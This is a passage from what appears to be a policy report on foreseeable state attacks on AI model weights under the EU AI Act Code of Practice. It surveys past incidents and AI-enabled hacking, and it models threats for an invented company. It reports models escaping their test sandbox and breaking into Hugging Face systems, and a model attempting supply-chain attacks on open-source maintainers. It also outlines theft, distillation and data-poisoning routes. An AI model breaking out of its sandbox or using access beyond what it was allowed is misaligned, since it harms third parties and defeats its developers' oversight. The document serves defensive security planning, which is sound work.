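In principle, the legal standard avoids hindsight because it depends on what a reasonable provider could have known at the time. Records from before the attack help a regulator apply this standard. Under Measure 10.1, Signatories record the key decisions in their risk assessment. Under Measure 7.2, they tell the AI Office which reasonably foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. A company that left SL5 attackers out of its threat model could name an official warning as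 such a condition. If the warning came, the company would have to update its Model Report.

Under an objective standard, a company is responsible for what it ought to have foreseen, so having no records is a weak defence. Lawyers may worry that a memo about foreign intelligence services shows that the company foresaw the threat, but a dated analysis with reasons at least shows that the company considered the question.

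### Attackers that a provider may leave out

Applied loosely, the means-and-motive test would be nearly useless for planning, because it would include almost every conceivable attacker, even a foreign army that could seize a data centre in California.

The frequency test helps exclude military seizures of Californian data centres, since there is no reason to think that they happen. A provider can also foresee an attacker without foreseeing everything the attacker is able to do. Its threat model might include a foreign intelligence service that recruits employees and exploits software flaws, but exclude a military assault by the same government.

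*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models and leaves key decisions about what the term covers to the companies themselves. Deciding which attackers are foreseeable raises the same problem. Even with a careful test, two companies with equally capable models could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, each with a respectable explanation.

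Numerical estimates of probability would make such differences visible. Measure 3.4 already requires Signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. If a company wrote "5 to 20 per cent over the life of the model", the AI Office could compare that estimate with others and question it.

### The precautionary principle

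Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a possible severe harm. The Code's recitals recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where missing or poor scientific data prevents a complete assessment of a systemic risk.

This supports including state attackers even when there is little evidence. If a company can't tell whether its chance of facing an SL5 attacker is 2 or 20 per cent, it shouldn't assume 2 per cent merely because nobody can prove the higher figure, especially if the stolen model could contribute to mass casualties.

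The principle has limits. The recital concerns scientific data about systemic risks rather than intelligence about attackers, and its only stated consequence is that companies should extrapolate trends in the adoption and development of models. Another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk. Teichmann finds the same division across the Act, with outright bans reflecting precaution and graded duties reflecting proportionality. The cybersecurity duty looks like a graded duty, so precaution is a good reason to include an uncertain attacker in the threat model, but not to treat the attack as certain.

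Measure 4.1 makes caution more concrete by requiring Signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, and security measures that attackers may get around. Signatories commit to this measure but not to the recital.

### Future models

Foreseeability also changes over time. A Security Goal has to reflect the expected capabilities of a company's models, so the company should consider who will want its next model as well as who wants the current one.

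The Code requires several forecasts that are relevant to whether an attack by a state is reasonably foreseeable. A company must estimate when it will reach a higher risk tier and state its assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. In its regular reviews of the Framework, the company covers how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. In the Model Report, it describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and how future models may differ.

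These forecasts should be consistent with the Security Goal. A company that predicts a model with expert hacking skills by autumn can't convincingly claim in the same year that no intelligence service would want its weights. The forecast might be wrong, but the company has to plan using its own best estimate, and a state can make a similar estimate from the company's public announcements.

### No ruling so far

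No court has ruled on when a state attack on an AI provider is reasonably foreseeable under the Act, or on what "expected threat actors" means in the Code. As of early December 2026, the AI Office hasn't published guidance on either question. The Commission's October report covers only Commitment 8, and there appears to be no similar report for Commitment 6.

Other official work in 2026 has touched on this question but not settled it. In July, the Commission presented a plan on AI and cybersecurity. Its summary of the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that malicious actors can use AI to attack at "unprecedented speed and scale", but doesn't specify which of these actors providers should prepare for. Signatories and the AI Office discussed the Safety and Security chapter the same month, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce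 meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Providers may first learn in private whether regulators consider an attack by a state reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if dialogue isn't enough. A provider could use such a dialogue to find out whether officials accept its reasons for leaving SL5 attackers out of its threat model. Other companies might not learn the answer, and a court could later disagree with it.

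Signatories to the Code have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so they would have to follow any guidance it publishes on this question. Until then, each provider has to choose a test and justify the result.

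## Who attacks AI developers, and how does AI change what attackers can do?

A provider needs to know who has attacked AI developers so far and what attackers can do now, whichever test of foreseeability it uses. The attackers in the best-known cases were insiders and opportunists. AI is giving ordinary attackers some abilities that RAND's 2024 scale assigned only to states.

### The public record

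In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so no weights were taken. Fortune (2024) reported no suspected link to a foreign government. One skilled person could plausibly have done this, which suggests OC2.

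The clearest case of theft to benefit a foreign state involves an employee. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. That doesn't mean a Chinese intelligence service recruited him. When the department first charged Ding, it accused him of secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors. He fits the insider half of OC3.

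Weights have leaked too. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks started with people outside the companies who had legitimate copies, so even perfect security on the developers' servers would not have prevented them.

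Outsiders have also used a restricted model without copying it. In 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, attributes this to a mix of insider knowledge and luck. One member had access through contract work for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's online address from information exposed in a breach at another company. The method was far less sophisticated than a state operation, although the model was among the most sensitive in the world.

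The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, a risk illustrated by an incident that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A model that can break into another company's servers could try the same on its developer's, where it may already have an account. The developer can't run a background check on a model, and thousands of copies with the same flaw may work there at once. Limited access, monitoring and two-person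 approval help against models as they do against people, provided the second approver isn't another copy of the same model.

### Distillation and theft

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

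A company that distils a model sends it many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to give similar answers. According to the agencies, the six companies collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also sent requests through grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

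For a threat model, distillation has little in common with the theft of weights, although commentators often call distillation theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, spoke of "theft via distillation" in a comment quoted by Just Security.

| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy of the model | Another model that imitates some of its abilities |
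| Access needed | The files or memory that hold the weights | Customer accounts |
| Data to move | 1 terabyte for the model in the earlier example, or 250 gigabytes compressed | Roughly 4 gigabytes per billion tokens |
| Provider's filters | No longer apply | Apply to every request |
| Main defences | Isolation, confidential computing, output limits | Spotting unusual accounts, altering answers, sharing warnings between providers |

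RAND's output limits would do little against distillation because of the difference in data volume. A few gigabytes of text, spread over many accounts and several months, are hard to notice in the normal traffic of a popular service. The agencies instead recommend watching for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for usage that is out of proportion to the subscription. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, and measures against distillation seem to involve the same trade-off.

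Distillation also differs from model extraction, the attack in RAND's list that recovers the weights through queries. RAND thinks only states could carry out model extraction. Distillation needs money, accounts and engineers who know how to train models. RAND's scale doesn't cover it, because RAND scored only attacks that help someone obtain the weights.

The advisory is weaker evidence of Chinese state involvement than its title might suggest. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not that the government ordered or ran them. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the release of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but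 they don't explain this. The Chinese embassy called a similar accusation from the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Even so, the advisory is some evidence of a motive. If the agencies are right, six companies valued American models enough to build their own development around copying them, and the Chinese government probably knew. A government that wants its industry to catch up might also want the weights. But distillation is a cheap and fairly safe way to copy most of a model's abilities, which makes a risky theft less attractive. Distillation is least useful for abilities that the provider's filters block, such as help with weapons, so those are the abilities for which a state would still gain most by stealing the weights.

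Under the AI Act, a provider can't treat distillation as only a commercial problem. Recital 115 lists "unauthorised access" and "circumvention of safety measures" among the dangers to consider, and a banned customer who returns through a proxy arguably does both. A provider that moved its weights to an SL4 facility would still have to address distillation separately.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

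None of the cases above is a confirmed OC4 or OC5 theft of weights. This is weak evidence of how often states attempt such thefts, because each case became public for a reason that wouldn't apply to a careful intelligence service. The LLaMA leaker posted the files for everyone to download. Prosecutors put Ding on trial. Two people who knew about the OpenAI intrusion told a reporter about it more than a year after it happened. A state that had copied a model's weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers.

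Companies often don't have to tell the public either. In July 2026 KQED noted that no rule required them to publicly disclose incidents in which a model escapes a test, although California requires disclosure of personal data breaches. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents by then. Google and Meta had done so too by September, so their silence in July was not evidence that their models had been contained. The Code requires Signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which informs officials but not necessarily other providers.

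The AI Office may itself be a target. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the European Commission among the victims of an attack that reportedly used Artex, an AI hacking framework. The AI Office is part of the Commission and normally receives unredacted descriptions of each Signatory's security. A state that wanted to steal a model could save months of reconnaissance by stealing those descriptions first.

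### What AI models can now attack

RAND published its scale in 2024, when AI models could help with hacking but could do little of it alone. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

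Observers disagreed about how much of an advance Mythos was. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that both sides had a point: Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

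AISI then built harder exercises. The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI set it up with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which had separate sections for corporate systems, administration and research. Each model began on a computer with a network connection but no account in the company. AISI told it only to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, and wrote or repaired their own tools.

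In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company in several ways:

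- A setup error in a router let the models pose as computers inside the network. They could skip the task of breaking in through the outer systems first.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was there to investigate alarms and throw the intruder out.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well with the simulation.
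- The machines lacked the security updates issued since September 2026.

AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking. This makes the result less informative about an ordinary criminal with a ChatGPT subscription, but more informative about states, the attackers that matter most here, because a state that trains its own model or has stolen one wouldn't face those safeguards either.

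The models completed a step towards stealing the weights but did not steal them. In a company at SL3 on RAND's scale, even an administrator's password shouldn't be enough to read the weights. A thief would still have to get past the dedicated machines that hold them and move hundreds of gigabytes out of the network without anybody noticing.

Evading detection may be harder for current models than breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra did not break into fully hardened targets. An intelligence service that wants to stay in a network for a year cares a great deal about evasion, but a gang that plans to copy the files and leave may not.

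### Attackers already use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. foxphilip writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also records semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors, which the previous year's edition had treated as largely hypothetical.

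Such cases make an operation harder to classify. RAND ranks operations by their resources, so one that needs a few officials and some computing time might be OC2 or OC3 even though a state runs it. Finding only three people behind an intrusion used to be a reasonable sign that no major service was involved, but it is a much weaker sign now.

Criminals use the same methods. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. For now, most of them seem to be doing familiar things faster and more often.

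Attackers don't necessarily need the best model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. But weaker models closed the gap when given cheap added software that steered them through the task, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A provider that assumes only a few companies' customers can mount such attacks may therefore be wrong within months.

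### Ten people and a million euros, with AI

When the Code's drafters adopted RAND's OC3 figures for outside attackers (the equivalent of ten professionals working for several months with up to EUR 1 million), skilled people were the scarce resource. The costs from Zero Energy allow a rough estimate of how much that has changed.

GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour ($168 for 15.4 hours). The table is based on the assumptions that a professional works 160 hours a month, that the OC3 operation lasts four months, and that a euro is worth a dollar.

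| | Human hours in the definition | Cost of the same hours from the model | RAND's budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: ten people for four months | 6,400 | $70,000 | $1 million |
| OC4: 100 people for a year | 192,000 | $2.1 million | $10 million |

A gang that spent its whole million on the model would get about 92,000 hours of work, or 14 times what its ten members could do in four months. That matches the work of more than 140 people over the same period. OC4 operations have 100 people, so an OC3 budget can now buy an OC4-sized workforce for four months.

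These figures are only a rough guide. In an hour, a model may get more done than an expert when reading code but be almost useless for judging whether an employee is lying. A thousand agents may all fail at the same obstacle. The price also applies only if the gang can use the model. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. A determined group would get some requests through but might lose its accounts. An open model avoids that problem but is somewhat less capable.

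Even if the estimate is ten times too generous, a gang could more than double its workforce on its existing budget. This is a problem for the Code's definition, which can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the AI agents count towards the "equivalent of ten" professionals, so the class stays as strong as it was in 2025, and a gang that buys a few hundred thousand euros' worth of computing time becomes too strong to belong to it. On the other, the definition counts people and money, whatever the money buys, so the attacker that every Signatory must keep out becomes stronger each time models get better or cheaper, without any change to the Code.

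The first reading fits the word "equivalent" better, but it wouldn't save a Signatory much work. Measure 6.1 also covers "other expected threat actors", and if gangs commonly use AI agents, a provider should expect a gang with the labour of a hundred professionals. Under either reading, the provider has to defend itself against criminals stronger than the OC3 class was when RAND described it.

### Advantages that states keep

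States have advantages over criminal groups besides labour. The table lists the main advantages that RAND ascribes to OC4 and OC5 attackers and shows how far AI could give them to a criminal group.

| State advantage | Can AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Many skilled hackers | To a large extent |
| A large stock of zero-days | Increasingly |
| Secret methods for breaking encryption | Possibly, with the most capable models |
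| A foothold in suppliers' software | In part |
| Control over hardware suppliers | No |
| Intercepted communications | No |
| Agents inside the company | No, though it can help to find and approach candidates |
| Entry to buildings and access to machines | No |
| Protection from arrest | No |

Zero-days are the most important thing AI can supply to attackers. Access to them at scale was one of the widest gaps between crime syndicates and routine state operations in RAND's scores for ordinary hacking. A model that finds flaws by itself narrows that gap. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed in that category.

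AI could help with some supply-chain attacks but not others. In tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on the people who maintain open-source software (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). A gang's agents could also try to slip malicious code into a program that an AI company uses. But more computing time won't enable the gang to intercept a shipment of chips or persuade a manufacturer to build in a weakness.

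Of the nine attacks that RAND considers feasible only for states, at most three seem like work that an AI model could do remotely: planting backdoors, model extraction and some side-channel attacks. The other six need people on site, influence over the company or physical access to its equipment. AI therefore moves criminals towards OC4 in hacking but changes little about what else they can do.

States also benefit when AI reduces the staff an operation needs. If a routine operation needs 20 people instead of 100, the same service can run more operations, and RAND's estimate of 100 OC4 operations a year per country would be too low. A service can't multiply its informers or burglars in the same way. Providers should therefore expect state hacking to increase faster than operations that combine hacking with recruitment and physical access. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)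 predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not fundamentally change their goals.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. RAND associates this kind of secret knowledge with OC5 attackers. The companies told the US government and are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

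This makes it less likely that secret mathematics will stay confined to a few intelligence services. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Another state with a leading AI developer might be able to repeat the work soon, but a gang probably can't, because it has no access to unreleased models and the companies are adding safeguards to the ones they sell.

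The consequences for protecting weights depend on which algorithms are affected, and the companies haven't named them. Encryption protects weights as they move between data centres, and confidential computing depends on digital signatures. If one of the weaknesses allowed an attacker to forge these signatures, several layers of defence could fail together. An attacker might also be able to decrypt transfers they had already recorded, so replacing the algorithm now would not protect weights already intercepted. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner.

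The announcement also gives states a new reason to attack these two companies. Their networks now contain unpublished ways to weaken widely used encryption, along with the models that discovered them. An intelligence service might value these more than any chatbot. After such a discovery, a provider would find it much harder to argue that it holds nothing worth a top-priority operation.

### What defenders gain

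Defenders have the same models, and so far they have used them on a larger scale than most attackers have. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

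AI-assisted defence could hurt states more than criminals. A state's stock of zero-days is valuable only as long as nobody else finds the flaws. If software makers use AI to search their own code, they will find many of these flaws much sooner. An intelligence service that relied on fifty stored exploits, for example, might discover that thirty no longer work, and would have to keep finding new ones.

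AI also helps defenders investigate a break-in. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agent. Few security teams could read that many records by hand in a few days. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, so that neither the attacker's data nor the passwords in it left the company, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

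Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more from AI for now, because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker can let an agent try anything and loses little if the agent crashes the target's server. A company that gave an agent the same freedom on its own systems might cause the outage it was trying to prevent. Fixes also help only once companies install them, and every update to a frontier developer's training cluster interrupts expensive work.

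By December the NCSC was urging all organisations to reconsider their risks. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes the progress of frontier models as a change in the "risk calculus" for everyone. AI developers are better placed than most to respond, since they can test their networks with their own strongest models before anyone else has access to those models. These tests can find a flawed router or an exposed password, but not an engineer who has accepted money from a foreign government. A state has more reason to bribe an engineer when its software exploits stop working.

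## How can a provider put SL4 and SL5 attackers into its threat model?

A provider that expects a state to try both zero-days and bribery needs a threat model detailed enough to show where to spend its money. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for building one. Samwald and colleagues require Signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk and to model how the risk could materialise. They call this "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. For state attackers a provider needs both, since the theft is a cybersecurity problem and its consequences are a systemic risk. It can combine them in six steps:

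1. List what is worth attacking.
2. Name the attackers by class, motive and aim.
3. Match the possible routes to the attackers who could use them.
4. Estimate how likely the attacks are to succeed.
5. Trace the harm that would follow.
6. Decide for each attacker whether to stop, delay, detect or accept the attack, and record why.

Delmond is an invented company in Rotterdam that has signed the Code, and all figures about it and its attackers are also invented. It rents a data centre in Norway from an American cloud company. The weights of its newest model, D4, fill 1 terabyte. D4 is about four months behind the world's most capable models but more capable at every dangerous task than any model available for download, so the Code's exemption for weaker models doesn't apply. The example is set in December 2026, when Delmond meets most of RAND's SL3 benchmark.

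### What is there to attack?

Delmond first looks for every copy of the weights. Nevo and colleagues distinguish five environments in which a company may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. Delmond finds copies in all five. The copy on another organisation's premises is at a bank in Frankfurt, where the bank's own staff guard it.

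Besides model weights, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers research and software that would help an attacker build a comparable model, inputs an attacker could poison, and outputs an attacker could use to copy the model. It aims to protect the confidentiality (nobody unauthorised can read them), integrity (nobody can secretly change them) and availability (they work when needed) of these assets. Delmond applies the same three goals to its own list of assets.

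| Asset | If an attacker reads it | If an attacker changes it | If an attacker destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The attacker runs D4 without restrictions | D4 writes code with hidden flaws | Customers lose the service |
| Training code and research | A rival builds better models | The next model turns out badly and nobody knows why | Research stops |
| Training data | A rival saves years of collecting and cleaning | Poisoned documents teach the model a hidden behaviour | Delmond has to collect it again |
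| Servers and chips | The attacker reads weights from memory | Altered hardware gives the attacker lasting access | Training stops for months |

### Algorithmic insights

The research in the second row includes algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term to cover methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the requirement by a factor of about 2.8. An attacker who was a year behind and stole all of that year's insights could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

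A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but only as one model, whereas stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains later, provided the thief has enough computing power, data and engineers. A state with its own AI industry could use the insights this way, while a gang would probably have to sell them. Stolen insights therefore matter most in the part of the threat model that deals with SL4 and SL5 attackers.

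RAND has a separate scale for protecting insights, ISL1 to ISL5, which covers the same five classes of attacker. A company could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The measures for insights are in addition to suitable protection for the weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

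Six of RAND's 44 attack vectors for insights were not in its work on weights. They include reading an employee's screen over their shoulder and coaxing ideas out of researchers in conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL3 the company sets up formal compartments. At ISL4 it separates them by encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This makes work harder for researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

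To decide which insights deserve this treatment, a company can ask how complex an insight is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, whether outsiders could infer it and how long it will stay valuable. Delmond has two worth considering:

- Its software for cleaning training data runs to 40,000 lines. Nobody could memorise it, and Delmond expects it to stay useful for years, so ISL3 is worth the trouble.
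- A training trick fits into two sentences. Most of the research team knows it, and competitors will probably discover it within a year. Delmond asks staff not to discuss it outside the company and spends nothing more.

Delmond also blocks its internal coding assistant from reading the data-cleaning software. RAND warns that an assistant with broad access could reveal compartmentalised information to employees who aren't allowed to see it.

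Since Commitment 6 doesn't cover insights, these decisions are largely commercial. They still belong in the threat model, because a state that can't get the weights may target the insights instead.

### Who would attack, and why?

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their safety tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, developers describe each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

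Zhang writes about people who misuse models, but the advice also suits a security team. A team that first works out which defences it can afford will be tempted to describe attackers those defences would stop.

RAND's classes already combine most of Zhang's attributes into one scale. They don't include the attacker's motive or aim, so Delmond adds both.

| Attacker | Class | Motive | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
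| Crime syndicate or dishonest employee | OC3 | Money | Copy D4 and sell it |
| Foreign intelligence service, routine operation | OC4 | Better hacking tools | Copy D4 |
| Foreign intelligence service, routine operation | OC4 | Access to Delmond's customers | Make D4 write code with hidden flaws |
| Leading state, top-priority operation | OC5 | A lead in AI | Copy Delmond's most advanced model |
| Leading state, top-priority operation | OC5 | Holding back a rival | Ruin a training run or the data centre |

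The attacker's aim determines which defences help. A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief by months, but it does nothing against a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire models that can automate AI research or to stop rivals from getting them. Thiergart and colleagues also vary their building rules according to whether a company worries only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research.

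Commercial losses are a poor measure of the danger of tampering. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, and the backdoor costs the company nothing in peacetime.

### The provider's own state

RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker. Delmond's "own state" could be the Netherlands, where its staff live, Norway, where its servers are, or the United States, whose law applies to its cloud company.

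Delmond separates legal orders from secret operations. If a court orders Delmond to hand over information, it can obey or appeal, but the order isn't a cyberattack and stronger security wouldn't address it. A secret operation by the same government would be unauthorised access, so the threat model should include it. That government might be able to enter the data centre legally or compel a supplier to help.

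Delmond considers secret operations by these three governments unlikely, since all of them can buy access to D4 or ask for it. It takes one inexpensive precaution by keeping the master keys for its stored weights in Rotterdam, so someone who seizes the disks in Norway can't read them. This doesn't protect weights already decrypted on running servers.

A provider that asks its own government for help also has to consider the risk from that government. Stronger defences may require an intelligence service to vet staff and test security, and that service would learn who can access the weights and where the defences are weak. For most providers the help is probably worth the risk. A company that distrusts its government has a harder choice, because it may be unable to reach SL5 without that government's help.

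### Which routes could each attacker take?

Each of RAND's attack vectors is a single technique, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign usually chains several together. Delmond therefore maps complete routes from the outside world to each asset. It uses RAND's scores to judge which attackers could carry out the hardest step of each route, then adjusts those judgements for its own defences.

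| Route | SL3 attacker | SL4 attacker | SL5 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit software flaws, take over an administrator's account and copy the weights over the network | Possible | Easier, with a large stock of zero-days | Easier still |
| Bribe one of the 40 engineers who can read the weights | Possible | Possible, with trained recruiters | Possible, with years to prepare |
| Get an agent hired, who enters the data centre and attaches a device to a server | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely |
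| Copy the weights from the bank in Frankfurt | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Plant poisoned documents in the training data | Possible | Possible | Likely |

The Frankfurt copy is the most urgent problem because every attacker could use it. Even a state with a billion dollars will take the cheapest route that works, so shielding the Norwegian data centre would be pointless while burglars can still get into the bank's server room. Delmond can end the arrangement or move the bank's copy into confidential computing, which lets the bank run the model without reading its weights.

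RAND's scores for weights don't cover the poisoned documents in the last row. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components, because both can arrive with an attack already inside. They want companies to hold new data in a separate staging area until automatic checks and human reviewers have cleared it. They concede that the best available checks aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so Delmond can't mark this route as closed.

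### How likely is a theft?

Suppose foreign services run ten operations against Delmond every year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting the weights. Each operation then fails with a probability of 0.95. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40 per cent.

If better security cuts the chance per operation to 1 per cent, the result is

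1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10, or about 10 per cent.

Over three years, with 30 operations, the figures rise to about 79 and 26 per cent. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks will therefore probably fail within a few years against a persistent attacker.

Real operations aren't independent, because they face the same defences. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the chips guarding Delmond's weights have an undiscovered flaw. If they do, each operation has a 50 per cent chance of success, and otherwise every operation fails. The average chance per operation is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft in a year falls from 40 per cent to about 10. If the flaw exists, however, about five of the ten operations succeed and several states may have the weights.

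Delmond should spend its money differently in these two situations. If the main danger is one shared flaw, it should pay experts to look for that flaw, because extra layers that rely on the same chips would fail when the chips do.

Operations also influence each other. A service that fails may learn the network's layout and do better next time. The calculation that assumes independence is therefore a starting point, and its result could be too high or too low.

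A provider can only guess the inputs to its threat model for SL5 attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many thefts states had attempted by then, so a provider can't calculate a success rate from this finding.

Delmond can at least calculate how much its guesses affect the estimated risk of theft. It assumes a 1 to 15 per cent chance each year of a top-priority operation against it, and a 20 to 80 per cent chance that such an operation would succeed. The chance of a theft is then between 0.2 and 12 per cent a year, or between 0.6 and 32 per cent over three years.

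A range this wide can still support a decision, even though it can't produce a precise risk score. Delmond asks what probability would change its plans. If it would pay to design a more secure site at any probability above 2 per cent over three years, most of the range supports paying. The safety margin that the Code requires for uncertain assessments also favours paying.

### What could a thief do with the model?

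A theft matters under the Code because of the systemic risk it creates. A provider can usefully compare what the attacker could do with the stolen model to what it could do without it. Zhang calls the difference marginal risk and notes that it is hard to measure because people rarely agree on the baseline.

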